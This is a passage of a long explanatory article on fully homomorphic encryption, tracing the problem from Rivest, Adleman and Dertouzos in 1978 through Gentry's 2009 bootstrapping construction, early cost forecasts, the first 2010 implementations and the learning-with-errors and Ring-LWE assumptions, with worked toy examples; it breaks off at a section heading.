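# Fully homomorphic encryption: proven possible in 2009, still costly in 2026

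## The problem posed in 1978 and how the cost of a solution is counted

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute any function of encrypted data without the secret key. The result is also encrypted, and only the key's owner can read it. A hospital could send encrypted patient records to a rented server, let the server run a statistical program over them and decrypt the answer at home. The server's operator would see only ciphertext (encrypted data), not plaintext (readable data). Three researchers at MIT posed the problem in 1978, and nobody knew whether it had a solution until Craig Gentry constructed one in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009). Computing on encrypted data with FHE has been much slower than ordinary computing ever since. The slowdown has shrunk by many orders of magnitude but is still large in 2026, though its size depends a good deal on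 which quantities are compared.

### A loan company with a rented computer

With ordinary encryption, a server can store data and return them but do little else. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry (2010) asked what a cloud provider without the key can do with encrypted data except send it back. Good encryption hides every relation between the original numbers, so adding two ciphertexts normally gives something that decrypts to a meaningless result. To get a sum, either the server must decrypt the data, which lets its operator read everything, or the customer must decrypt them and do the work it had hoped to hand over.

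The original version of this complaint concerns a small loan company in the 1970s, when firms rented time on somebody else's mainframe. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, supposed that the company did not trust the mainframe's system programmers and therefore stored only encrypted records there. It still wanted to know the average size of its loans, next month's income from payments, and how many loans exceeded $5,000. It could buy its own computer, which was expensive and left its own programmers to worry about. It could fetch the ciphertexts back to the office and do the sums there, at a high cost in communications. Or it could persuade the mainframe's owner to alter the hardware so that plaintext existed only for brief moments inside the processor. (Chip makers now sell a descendant of this idea, the trusted execution environment or TEE,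 a sealed area of a processor that keeps the machine's operator out.)

The company's remaining option, which was new, was to encrypt its records so that the mainframe could work on the ciphertexts directly. Rivest and colleagues called such an encryption a "privacy homomorphism", after the algebraic term for a map that preserves operations. If φ is decryption, the mainframe needs an operation ⊕ on ciphertexts for which φ(a ⊕ b) = φ(a) + φ(b) to perform addition, and a similar counterpart for every other operation the company uses.

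Rivest and colleagues set six requirements, three for efficiency and three for security. Encrypting and decrypting should be easy, operations on ciphertexts should be efficient, and a ciphertext should not be much larger than the data it encrypts. An attacker should not learn to decrypt from many ciphertexts, from known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, or from the operations themselves. They closed by asking whether the approach had "enough utility to make it worthwhile in practice".

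They also found that a privacy homomorphism is insecure if the mainframe can encrypt constants of its choosing and see which of two encrypted numbers is smaller. A dishonest programmer can compare a loan with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until he overshoots, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains it. This reveals a loan of $37,000 after 32 comparisons. They concluded that privacy homomorphisms were of "inherently limited applicability", since even counting the loans over $5,000 requires comparing each loan with a known constant. FHE avoids this attack because the outcome of each comparison stays encrypted. The server computes an encrypted 0 or 1 for every loan and adds them up without learning any of them.

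### One operation at a time

Rivest and Adleman already had a working example in RSA, the public-key system they had just invented with Adi Shamir. Textbook RSA encrypts a number m by raising it to a public power e and keeping the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. With toy values of N = 55 and e = 3, the number 2 encrypts to 2³ = 8, and 3 encrypts to 3³ = 27. A server that knows neither plaintext can multiply the ciphertexts to get 8 × 27 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 55. 51 is also the encryption of 6, because 6³ = 216. This works for any two plaintexts because xᵉ · yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ.

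Adding the two ciphertexts does not work. Their sum is 35, but 5 encrypts to 15, and the key's owner would decrypt 35 to 40. A loan company cannot use RSA to compute an average, because an average requires sums.

Schemes with both operations were easy enough to write down. In one of the 1978 examples, the user picks secret primes p and q and stores each number x as the pair (x mod p, x mod q), and the server adds and multiplies the pairs component by component. But anyone who knows a few of the plaintexts can find the key. If p is 11, the number 100 has first component 1 and the number 60 has first component 5. Subtracting each component from its number gives 99 and 55, which are both multiples of p, and their greatest common divisor is 11. With this and similar arguments, *On Privacy Homomorphisms* (Brickell and Yacobi, 1988) broke all four of the 1978 schemes that could add, two of them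 from ciphertext alone. Only the multiplicative scheme based on RSA was left. In the discussion printed with the 1978 paper, Rabin had pointed out that a bank's depositor knows some of the bank's data, and Rivest answered that he did not find any of his examples very satisfactory for that kind of reason.

Textbook RSA always encrypts the same number to the same ciphertext (2 always becomes 8), so anyone can uncover a loan amount by encrypting every plausible amount under the public key and looking for a match. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, argued that encryption should hide every fact about a message, not just the message itself, and so must use randomness to give each message many possible ciphertexts. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. A 0 becomes a random square modulo N, and a 1 becomes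 a random non-square of a kind that no known method can efficiently tell from a square without the factors of N. With N = 55 again, 2 and 7 are both encryptions of 1. Their product, 14, equals 17² modulo 55, so it is an encryption of 0.

So multiplying ciphertexts adds the hidden bits modulo 2 (XOR). The scheme supports this addition and is secure under a plausible assumption, but it encrypts each bit as a number as long as N. If N is 2,048 bits long, the ciphertexts take 2,048 times the space of the data.

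*Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999) introduced a scheme that needs much less space. It encrypts a plaintext m as c = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n², where g and n are public and r is random. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of g and gives g^(m₁ + m₂) · (r₁r₂)ⁿ mod n², a valid encryption of the sum modulo n. Plaintexts are numbers below n and ciphertexts are numbers below n², so encryption only doubles the length of the data. The scheme would give the loan company its total, and the average after one division at the office, but it cannot multiply an encrypted balance by an encrypted interest rate.

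The company could not have done this until 2005, when *Evaluating 2-DNF Formulas on Ciphertexts*, by Boneh, Goh and Nissim, presented a scheme that allows any number of additions and one multiplication. The scheme uses a bilinear map, which takes two elements of one mathematical group to an element of another so that the exponents multiply. The product of two ciphertexts is therefore in the second group, where additions still work but there is no further map for another multiplication. Decryption also involves a search whose time grows with the square root of the range of possible answers, so the user has to know beforehand that the answer is small. With this scheme the company could compute balance times rate, summed over all loans, if the total is small enough. It could not compute two periods of compound interest at a hidden rate, because that requires multiplying by the rate twice.

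Boneh and colleagues described supporting unlimited addition and multiplication together as a long-standing open question, 27 years after it was posed. By contrast, Brakerski (2018) observed in *Fundamentals of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that support for just one operation appeared in so many public-key schemes, based on such different mathematics, that it might have seemed unavoidable.

### Why two operations are enough

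A scheme that can add and multiply without limit can run any program. For bits x and y, x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). All digital computation can be built from these gates. According to Gentry, a program that takes T steps becomes a network of at most about T log T gates, up to a small constant factor. Addition alone is not enough, because adding bits modulo 2 is XOR, and no combination of XORs produces an AND.

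Such a network is a circuit, a program written as a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications with no branches that depend on the data. Without such branches, "if b then x, else y" becomes bx + (1 − b)y, and the server has to compute both x and y because it cannot see b.

Circuits have a size, the number of gates, and a depth, the largest number of multiplications that follow one another. Multiplying eight numbers in a row takes seven multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before, so the depth is 7. Multiplying them in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two, also takes seven multiplications, but the depth is only 3. On plaintext, a single processor core does about the same work either way. Under encryption, depth matters a great deal because the known FHE schemes hide a small random error, the noise, in every ciphertext, and multiplication makes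 it grow fastest. Because of this growth, a levelled scheme handles circuits only up to a depth that the user fixes in advance. Boneh, Goh and Nissim's scheme handles circuits of depth one.

### The definition

The modern definition in *Homomorphic Encryption* (Halevi, 2017) starts with four algorithms. All four depend on a security parameter λ, commonly 128, which measures how hard the scheme is to break.

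- KeyGen(λ) produces a secret key sk and a public key pk.
- Encrypt(pk, m) turns a bit m into a ciphertext c.
- Decrypt(sk, c) turns a ciphertext back into a bit.
- Evaluate(pk, C, c₁, …, cₜ) takes a circuit C with t inputs, and one ciphertext for each input, and produces a new ciphertext c′.

Ordinary public-key encryption has KeyGen, Encrypt and Decrypt. Evaluate is the addition, and it needs no secret.

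Correctness means that decrypting c′ gives C(m₁, …, mₜ), the circuit's output on the plaintexts. A scheme is fully homomorphic if this holds for every circuit, and levelled if it holds only for circuits up to a depth chosen at key generation.

Semantic security is the present form of Goldwasser and Micali's standard. An adversary receives the public key and an encryption of either 0 or 1, and has to say which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The scheme is secure if no adversary running in polynomial time can beat that by more than a negligible margin, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/λᵏ for every constant k. The condition does not need to mention Evaluate because, as Brakerski notes, Evaluate uses only public information, so an adversary could run it anyway.

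Randomness also keeps the server from learning which file a client retrieves. Suppose a client asks for one encrypted file out of a thousand without revealing which. The server computes an encrypted copy of the right file and sends it. If the server compares that ciphertext with the thousand it has stored, it will find no match, because the same file has a vast number of encryptions and nobody without the key can tell that two of them encrypt the same file.

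Correctness and semantic security are still not enough, because a trivial scheme satisfies both. In this scheme, Evaluate just returns the circuit together with all the input ciphertexts, and Decrypt decrypts each ciphertext and then runs the circuit. The scheme handles every function and is exactly as secure as the underlying encryption. But to average a million loans, the server sends back a million ciphertexts and the client decrypts and averages them, which amounts to the loan company's plan of fetching all its data back to the office.

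Compactness requires a fixed polynomial B such that the ciphertext for one output bit is never longer than B(λ), whatever the circuit. Neither the maximum length of the reply nor the client's work in decrypting it then grows with the number of gates. The swindle is not compact, because its reply contains all the inputs and the circuit. Compactness was the difficult requirement to meet. Halevi notes that techniques for fully homomorphic encryption without it go back to the early 1980s.

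Compactness limits the client's work but not the server's. To bound the server's work, Gentry calls Evaluate efficient if its running time is at most S · g(λ), where S is the number of gates in the circuit and g can be any polynomial. At λ = 128, λ³ is about 2 million and λ⁶ about 4.4 trillion, and a scheme that took either number of steps per gate would be fully homomorphic by definition. One can therefore prove that FHE exists without answering the 1978 paper's closing question, whether it is worthwhile in practice.

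The definition also doesn't include a check that the server ran the circuit it was asked to run. A server could skip the computation and encrypt a made-up answer under the public key, and the client would normally have no way to tell. The ability to alter ciphertexts can also be a weakness. In Brakerski's example, Alice and Bob submit encrypted bids at an auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid x, but he turns her ciphertext into an encryption of x + 1 and wins by the smallest possible margin. Applications that need protection against either kind of cheating have to add it separately, which adds overhead.

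### Counting the cost

Overhead is the amount of a resource, such as time or memory, that a computation uses under encryption, divided by the amount the same computation uses on plaintext. An overhead figure is hard to interpret unless its source names the resource, the plaintext program and the machine that program ran on.

Running time can be reported as latency or as amortised time. Latency is the wait from request to answer. Amortised time is the time per value when one operation acts on many values at once, which many schemes allow through packing, the storing of many values in one ciphertext. The two measures can give very different slowdowns for the same code on the same machine. Suppose, for illustration, that an encrypted operation takes 4 seconds and acts on 4,096 packed values, and that the plaintext operation takes 1 microsecond per value. A user with one value waits 4 seconds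 instead of 1 microsecond, a 4,000,000-fold slowdown. A user with 4,096 values also waits 4 seconds, which is about 977 microseconds per value, so the amortised slowdown is about 977-fold.

The smaller slowdown, 977-fold per loan, is also more fragile, because it assumes a full ciphertext and a plaintext program that runs on one processor core. With only 100 loans to process, 3,996 places in the ciphertext are empty and the slowdown per loan is 40,000-fold. Spreading the plaintext program evenly over sixteen cores, as any competent programmer would if speed mattered, raises the slowdown from 977-fold to 15,625-fold without any change to the encryption.

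The ratio of ciphertext size to data size determines how much the client uploads and how much the server stores. It was 2,048 in the Goldwasser-Micali example and about 2 for Paillier. With packing, the ratio depends on how full the ciphertext is. A one-megabyte ciphertext is 64 times as large as its contents if it holds 4,096 four-byte values, and 262,144 times as large if it holds only one.

Memory is separate from storage and covers everything the server must keep available while it computes, including the ciphertexts, the intermediate results and usually an evaluation key, the public material that Evaluate uses. A job that fits in a processor's fast cache on plaintext may far exceed it under encryption, and the processor then spends much of its time waiting for data.

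The monetary cost combines the other measures, and it need not rise in proportion to running time. If the encrypted job reaches its 977-fold slowdown only on a machine that rents for ten times the price of the plaintext machine, the bill is about 9,770 times as high. Whether that matters to a customer depends on the size of the original bill. If the machines rent for the same price, a query that costs a thousandth of a cent on plaintext costs about one cent at a 977-fold slowdown, which many customers might pay for privacy. At the same ratio, a company that spends $1 million a month on plaintext computing would pay $977 million a month.

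## Gentry's 2009 construction and the forecasts made about it

Gentry found the solution during a summer internship at IBM in 2008, while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. He had a scheme that could add and multiply only a limited number of times before the noise in its ciphertexts made them unreadable, even with the key. He was stuck at that limit for several months, according to Stanford Engineering's *Craig Gentry wins dissertation award*. Then he asked whether the scheme could remove enough noise to continue by running its own decryption procedure on encrypted data.

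### Noise

The limit is easiest to see in a scheme that uses only whole numbers. Gentry sketched a toy version in his thesis, *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (2009), then developed it fully with Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. He used the developed version to explain FHE in his 2010 article.

The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit b, the user takes a random multiple of p and adds a small number, called the noise, that is even if b is 0 and odd if b is 1. The ciphertext is c = kp + 2x + b, where k and x are random and x is small. To decrypt, the key's owner subtracts the multiple of p nearest to c and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. This works as long as the noise lies between −p/2 and p/2. Beyond that range, the nearest multiple is no longer kp.

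The noise is needed for security. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone with a few of them could find p by computing their greatest common divisor, much as Brickell and Yacobi did with the 1978 schemes.

Suppose p is 1001. One encryption of 1 is 3 × 1001 + 5 = 3008, with noise 5, and one encryption of 0 is 5 × 1001 + 4 = 5009, with noise 4. Their sum is 8017, which is 8 × 1001 + 9. The remainder 9 is the sum of the two noises, and because it is odd, the result decrypts to 1, which is correct for 1 + 0.

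Multiplying ciphertexts multiplies their remainders. The square of 3008 is 9,048,064, or 9039 × 1001 + 25, and since 25 is odd, it decrypts correctly to 1 × 1 = 1. Squaring again gives 81,867,462,148,096, which is 625 more than a multiple of 1001. But 625 is larger than p/2 = 500.5, so the nearest multiple is now the next one up, and the remainder is 625 − 1001 = −376. That is even, so the owner reads 0 instead of 1 and cannot tell from the number that the answer is wrong.

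A longer key allows only slightly deeper computations. If fresh ciphertexts have noise of at most n and decryption works with noise up to N, then d levels of multiplication can raise the noise to n^(2ᵈ), so the scheme can handle a depth of about log log N − log log n. Starting from noise 5, ten levels require a key p of more than 700 digits, and twenty levels require about 733,000 digits. Each further level doubles the length of the key. Gentry calls a scheme with such a limit "somewhat homomorphic".

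His original construction used ideal lattices instead of whole numbers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space that can have many dimensions, and the multiples of p form a one-dimensional lattice. A ciphertext is a grid point plus a short offset, which carries the message and acts as the noise. In an ideal lattice, the points correspond to polynomials, so you can multiply them as well as add them.

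Lattices also gave Gentry a public key. The same grid has many bases, sets of vectors that generate all its points. A good basis makes it easy to find the grid point nearest to a ciphertext, which is believed to be very hard with a bad one. The user publishes a bad basis, which is enough for encryption, and keeps a good one secret. In his thesis, Gentry did not know whether the number p had a comparable public form. The later whole-number scheme instead publishes a long list of encryptions of 0, and anyone can encrypt a bit by adding it to a random selection from the list.

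Another defect of the toy scheme is that its ciphertexts grew from 4 digits to 14 in two multiplications. In the lattice scheme, as Gentry described it in his 2009 conference paper, the server reduces every sum and product modulo the public basis. This keeps ciphertexts at a fixed length, as compactness requires.

### Bootstrapping

The key's owner can remove noise by decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting the result again, but the server can't do this because it doesn't have the key. Gentry's idea, which he called bootstrapping, was to give the server the key in encrypted form so that it could decrypt the ciphertext without seeing the plaintext.

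1. The owner generates two key pairs. She encrypts every bit of secret key 1 under public key 2 and publishes the result.
2. The server has a noisy ciphertext c, which hides a bit b under key 1. It encrypts every bit of c under public key 2, so that b now sits inside two layers of encryption.
3. The server takes the decryption procedure, written as a circuit whose inputs are the bits of a key and the bits of a ciphertext. It evaluates this circuit on the encrypted bits of secret key 1 and of c.
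4. Decrypting c with secret key 1 gives b. The server has carried out that same computation under key 2, so it ends up with an encryption of b under key 2.

Evaluating the decryption circuit removes the inner layer of encryption along with its noise, because decryption discards any noise within the limit. The evaluation adds noise to the new ciphertext, but the bound on that noise depends only on the circuit and the fresh encryptions that went into it. The bound is therefore the same whether the original ciphertext had little noise or was almost unreadable.

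Refreshing a ciphertext helps only if the new noise is low enough for the server to compute at least one more gate. Gentry therefore called a scheme bootstrappable if it can evaluate its own decryption circuit followed by a NAND gate. The combined circuit has two copies of the decryption circuit, one for each input, with the NAND gate joining their outputs. NAND computes 1 − xy, and any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. The server goes through the program gate by gate, refreshing both inputs and then combining them. A program of a million NAND gates can therefore take two million decryptions under encryption. If the scheme can evaluate several levels of gates after decryption, the server can refresh less often.

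Gentry explained the condition with a jeweller called Alice, who lets her employees assemble jewellery only inside locked glove boxes. The boxes are defective, so their gloves stiffen after a minute. Alice therefore hands out extra boxes, each containing the key to the previous box. When the first box's gloves stiffen, the employee puts that box inside the second, unlocks it using the second box's gloves, and continues the assembly. This works only if unlocking a box takes less than a minute.

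### Squashing the decryption circuit

Gentry's lattice scheme did not quite meet the condition. If r is the length of the longest offset that still decrypts correctly and n is the number of dimensions, the scheme could evaluate circuits of depth roughly log log r, but decryption seemed to need a depth on the order of log n + log log r. Increasing r also made the decryption circuit deeper, because decryption then needed more precise arithmetic. Gentry called it "a close call" and did not prove that a shallower decryption circuit was impossible.

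The whole-number scheme shows where the depth comes from. Rounding the quotient c/p to the nearest whole number and multiplying by p gives the multiple of p nearest to c. Because p is odd, this multiple is odd exactly when the rounded quotient is odd. The hidden bit is therefore 0 if c and the rounded quotient have the same parity and 1 otherwise. For the ciphertext 3008, the quotient is about 3.005, which rounds to 3. Since 3008 is even and 3 is odd, the bit is 1.

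Reading off the parity of c takes no work, but computing the quotient means multiplying c by the secret number 1/p to many digits. Long multiplication produces a row of partial products for each digit, and adding all those rows, with their carries, requires a deep circuit.

Gentry's remedy, which he called squashing, moves most of this multiplication out of the encrypted computation. In the whole-number version, the owner publishes a long list of random-looking numbers, a secret handful of which add up to 1/p (give or take a multiple of 2, which does not affect parity). Anyone can multiply c by every number on the list outside the encrypted computation, since both are public. Decryption then consists of selecting the right handful of products, adding them and rounding. The new secret key records which numbers belong to the handful. Gentry showed that this addition takes a depth of roughly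 the logarithm of the handful's size, however long the list is.

He also halved the scheme's noise limit, which in the toy example would lower it from 500 to about 250. The quotient then always lies within a quarter of a whole number, so the circuit can add the products with little precision and still round correctly. These changes made the decryption circuit shallow enough for the scheme to be bootstrappable.

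### Two extra assumptions

Before squashing, the scheme's security rested only on the assumption that, without a good basis for the lattice, nobody can efficiently tell a point unusually close to the grid from a random one. Squashing requires a second assumption because the published list contains a hint about the secret key. Nobody must be able to pick out the handful, or even tell the list from one without such a handful, which is known as the sparse subset sum problem. Cryptographers had studied similar problems since the 1980s and 1990s, when some schemes had a slow device hand most of an RSA decryption to an untrusted server.

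The two assumptions place opposing demands on t, the number of members in the handful. The best attack on the handful that Gentry knew of takes about 2ᵗ steps, so t should be large. But a larger t makes decryption deeper, so the scheme must tolerate more noise, which makes the lattice problem easier. Gentry roughly estimated that an attack on a lattice of n dimensions takes about 2^(n/t) steps. The two attacks are equally hard when t is the square root of n, so security of 2^λ requires a t of about λ and an n of about λ². At λ = 128, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the handful has 128 members and the lattice has 16,384 dimensions. A scheme for very shallow circuits, without squashing or bootstrapping, could use a number of dimensions roughly proportional to λ.

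Handling circuits of any depth requires another assumption. Each refresh moves the data from one key to the next, so the owner needs a chain of keys as long as the circuit is deep and has to choose that length in advance, which makes the scheme levelled. To remove the limit, she can encrypt the secret key under its own public key and let the server reuse that encryption for every refresh. She then has to assume that the scheme stays secure, because the ordinary definition of security does not cover an adversary who sees an encryption of the secret key.

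For a chain, Gentry could prove that publishing the encrypted keys is safe. The proof starts from the last secret key, which the owner never publishes, even in encrypted form. Encryptions under that key look the same as encryptions of 0, so they reveal nothing about the key before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier key. A loop has no last key to start from, so one has to assume that it is safe. This assumption is called circular security. Gentry first tried to prove circular security for his scheme. He credited the cryptographer Ran Canetti with suggesting the levelled version, which made that proof unnecessary.

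Some of Gentry's colleagues were wary at first. He presented the result in 2009 at STOC, a theory conference, but the programme committee did not give it the Best Paper Award. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who attended, wrote in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that, as he understood it, the committee had concerns about the correctness of at least part of the paper and did not want to honour a cryptosystem that somebody might break half a year later. He added that Gentry's paper might one day count as the best ever passed over for the prize.

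Daniele Micciancio, a lattice cryptographer, wrote in *A First Glimpse of Cryptography’s Holy Grail*, his introduction to Gentry's 2010 article, that many researchers had thought FHE impossible before Gentry's discovery, but that most were now convinced it existed. He expected that several such schemes, "more or less efficient ones", were still to be found. This was a reasonable inference because bootstrapping works for any scheme that can evaluate its own decryption and one more gate, so a better starting scheme would give better FHE without a new theory.

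### What the theorem guarantees about cost

Gentry proved that the server's work is at most the size of the circuit times some polynomial in λ. In the levelled version, the polynomial also involves the depth. Doubling the circuit's size at the same depth therefore doubles the bound on the work. The earlier schemes that could in principle compute any function had no such guarantee. In a 2009 interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Gentry said that their running time grew exponentially with the function (*IBM researcher Craig Gentry discusses breakthrough*). If the running time is 2ˢ for a function of size s, doubling s squares the running time.

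The theorem establishes how the total computation grows with the size of the program, but the computation per gate can be any polynomial in λ. Gentry worked out the exponents for his own scheme. The right-hand column below gives the values of his formulas at λ = 128, without constants or logarithmic factors, so its entries are not running times.

| Version | Work per gate | At λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
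| With bootstrapping, before the main optimisations | λ⁹ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| With two optimisations | λ⁶ | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| With a third, of questionable security | λ⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| No bootstrapping, constant depth | λ | 128 |

The gap between the last row and the others results from removing the depth limit, and Gentry traced it to three causes. Running decryption under encryption roughly squares the computation required, because every step of decryption becomes an operation on large ciphertexts. Squashing makes the circuit shallower but much larger. Balancing the two security assumptions requires a lattice with many more dimensions. Removing the limit also increases memory use. With the first optimisation, the encrypted secret key has about λ⁶ bits, which would be some 550 gigabytes at λ = 128.

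He argued that λ⁶ was not entirely unreasonable, since RSA has the same exponent. To resist the best known factoring method, an RSA modulus needs on the order of λ³ bits, and one exponentiation with a modulus of that length takes about λ⁶ steps. The comparison understates FHE's disadvantage, because an RSA user does one or two exponentiations per message, while an FHE server would do this much work for every gate of a program. The exponents are also a poor guide to practice. At λ = 128, λ³ is about 2.1 million, yet the usual RSA modulus at that security level has 3,072 bits. The formula is too high by a factor of almost 700 because it omits constants and logarithms. The λ⁶ for FHE could be wrong by a similar or larger factor, in either direction.

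### The forecasts of 2009

In August 2009, Gentry told the IAPP that the scheme had no implementation yet, only a mathematical description, so nobody could measure its performance. Forecasters that year relied on exponents like these and on their judgement about how fast cryptographers would improve them.

The best-known figure came from Gentry himself, who told Communications of the ACM in *Cloud Computing Spurs New Encryption Solutions* that Google would take a trillion times as long to search the whole web for an encrypted query as for a readable one. He added that he hoped to make the algorithm more efficient. A trillion is close to the λ⁶ in the table, but the article gives no derivation, and the figure is not a slowdown per gate. An ordinary search engine looks up a few entries in an index, whereas an encrypted search has to process every page, so part of the slowdown would remain even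 if encrypted gates ran as fast as plain ones.

In *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, a blog post of July 9, 2009, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the scheme an amazing piece of work but "completely impractical." Applying Moore's law to the trillionfold slowdown, he calculated that it would be 40 years before an encrypted search was as efficient as an ordinary search was then, and he thought even this was optimistic. He wrote "Maybe someday, but not in my lifetime" about IBM's hopes for encrypted spam filters and medical records.

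The 40-year figure assumes that computers double in speed every year, since a trillion is about 2⁴⁰. Under the more common version of Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, it would be 80 years. Faster chips also speed up the ordinary search. After 40 annual doublings, the encrypted search would take as long as a plain search took in 2009, but it would still be a trillion times slower than a plain search on the new machines. Hardware that speeds up both computations equally can make FHE fast enough for a fixed task, but it cannot reduce the overhead. That requires better algorithms, or chips that speed up encrypted computation more than plain computation.

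Schneier did not expect better algorithms to help much, because he regarded the slowness as "an inherent limitation in the algorithm" that optimisation could not remove. Part of his reasoning was mistaken. He wrote that ciphertexts, and the work of encrypting and decrypting, grow enormously with the number of operations, but in Gentry's scheme, which is compact, they do not. He also wrote that one must fix the number of operations in advance. The levelled version does require fixing the depth, but circular security removes that restriction. His stronger point was that even a simple program becomes an enormous number of gates, since each gate would incur the full overhead.

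StorageNewsletter's *Method to Fully Process Encrypted Data Without Knowing Its Content* (2009) carried IBM's press release on July 3. It was the kind of announcement Schneier was objecting to. IBM wrote that computer vendors "will be able to fully analyze data" for clients without seeing any of it, and listed sales analysis, spam filters for encrypted email and the protection of medical records as possible uses. Private web search might come "one day". Charles Lickel, a vice president, compared the technique to a layperson performing flawless neurosurgery while blindfolded. The release included no running time and no date.

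IBM was more careful elsewhere, telling the IAPP that the technology was years away. J.R. Rao, who led the company's secure software group, compared the invention to the Wright brothers' first flight, according to siliconindia's *IBM's breakthrough encryption for the Web* (2009), a summary of a Business Week report. He meant that something big was possible but not yet commercially viable.

Gentry's forecast was narrower than IBM's or Schneier's, and the most useful of the three. He told the IAPP that researchers would probably make the algorithms significantly faster over the next couple of years, and that hardware would improve speed much less in that time. He thought it made sense to pick this "low-hanging fruit" before trying to sell anything. He declined to guess when the scheme would be ready for databases because he thought such guesses were dangerous. But he said that simple functions,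 perhaps including a database JOIN (which combines records from two tables), might be shallow enough to avoid bootstrapping, and that the scheme was much closer to practical for these.

In his thesis, Gentry had also suggested starting with jobs where nobody is waiting for the answer. A mail server could run a spam filter on an encrypted message and attach the result as a single encrypted bit. The recipient would decrypt that bit later and open the message only if it was not spam.

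He was right about the algorithms, which improved far faster than hardware did, although the overhead is still large in 2026. In 2010, before there was a working product, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was about to award $20 million to research groups that would try to make FHE fast, according to Stanford Engineering.

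## 2010 to 2012: first running code and a large fall in theoretical cost

In 2010, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren made the first attempt to implement Gentry's scheme. They got the somewhat homomorphic version working but could not bootstrap it. They estimated that the squashed decryption procedure would be a polynomial whose highest-degree terms multiply a few hundred encrypted values together. Evaluating it would have required a lattice of about 130 million dimensions, but they could not generate keys for more than 2,048.

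In *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, Gentry and Halevi worked on both obstacles. They reduced the degree of the squashed decryption to only 15. They also found a faster way to generate keys, with a running time that grows as n^1.5 instead of n^2.5, where n is the number of dimensions. This made it feasible to work in 32,768 dimensions, and they ran the whole scheme at that size, including bootstrapping.

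### Half an hour per bit

*A Working Implementation of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Gentry and Halevi, 2010) gave timings for four settings. Gentry and Halevi had planned to use an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer but found that a server with a 2.83 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 24 gigabytes of memory was enough.

| Setting | Dimensions | Generating the keys | Public key | One bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
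| Toy | 512 | 2.4 seconds | 17 MB | 6 seconds |
| Small | 2,048 | 40 seconds | 70 MB | 31 seconds |
| Medium | 8,192 | 8 minutes | 285 MB | 3 minutes |
| Large | 32,768 | 2 hours | 2.3 GB | 30 minutes |

Only the settings in the last two rows, with 8,192 and 32,768 dimensions, might be secure enough for practical use, according to what Gentry and Halevi called a rather crude analysis. They published challenges at all four sizes for others to attack. The toy setting shows that the code works but offers no real protection.

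Each bootstrapping refreshes a single bit. If every gate needs one refresh, a program of a million gates takes 57 years in the large setting. A plaintext processor that evaluates one gate per nanosecond would finish in a millisecond, so FHE is about 1.8 trillion times slower. That is close to Gentry's 2009 figure for web search, although web search is a different computation. The estimate understates the slowdown, because an ordinary processor handles 64 bits in one instruction.

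In the large setting, storing one encrypted bit also took up to about 1.6 megabytes, because each ciphertext was a whole number of up to 13 million bits. Encryption took 5.3 seconds per bit, even when the program encrypted many bits at once.

FHE existed as software within about a year of the 2009 proof, but it had no practical use. Most of the later improvement came from replacing the scheme, starting with the mathematical problem it was based on.

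### Learning with errors

School algebra gives a quick method for solving linear equations that also works when all arithmetic is modulo some number q. In the learning with errors problem (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, every equation is slightly wrong, so this method fails.

The secret is a list s of n numbers modulo q. Each equation consists of a random public list a and the number

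b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q,

where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and e is a small random error. The LWE assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell a collection of such pairs (a, b) from pairs in which b is also random.

For q = 97 and the secret s = (12, 35), two exact equations are 5s₁ + 8s₂ = 49 and 20s₁ + 3s₂ = 54, modulo 97, and elimination recovers 12 and 35. Adding 1 to the first right-hand side and subtracting 1 from the second gives 50 and 53, and the same elimination then returns (34, 82). Elimination multiplies the equations by large numbers, which also multiplies the small errors. An attacker can still find two unknowns by trying all 9,409 possible secrets. Several hundred unknowns give too many secrets to try, and the known faster attacks are also too slow if n is large enough for the chosen q and error size.

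To encrypt a bit m, the owner of the secret makes the error even and adds the bit to it:

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + 2e + m mod q.

With a = (5, 8), e = 2 and m = 1, b is 49 + 5 = 54. To decrypt, she computes 54 − 49 = 5, which is odd, so m = 1. As in Gentry's whole-number scheme, the parity of the noise gives the message, and decryption fails once the noise exceeds q/2.

LWE had stronger theoretical support than the assumptions behind the 2009 scheme, because Regev had proved that an efficient method for solving random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in their hardest cases. But LWE takes up a lot of space, because every equation needs its own list of n random numbers.

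In 2010, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev introduced Ring-LWE, which builds many equations from one list of numbers. In Ring-LWE, a, s and e become polynomials with d coefficients, and the rule x^d = −1 keeps products from growing longer. The formula is still b = a · s + e, with the coefficients taken modulo q. For d = 2, let a = 5 + 8x and s = s₁ + s₂x. Since x² = −1, the product a · s is (5s₁ − 8s₂) + (8s₁ + 5s₂)x. Its two coefficients give two equations in the two unknowns, built from only the numbers 5 and 8.

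At d = 1,024, one polynomial of 1,024 coefficients replaces a table of 1,048,576 random numbers. Fast Fourier methods also multiply such polynomials in roughly d log d steps instead of d². Ring-LWE therefore needs far less storage and computation than plain LWE, but its equations have a regular pattern that an attacker might one day exploit.

### Multiplying without a longer ciphertext

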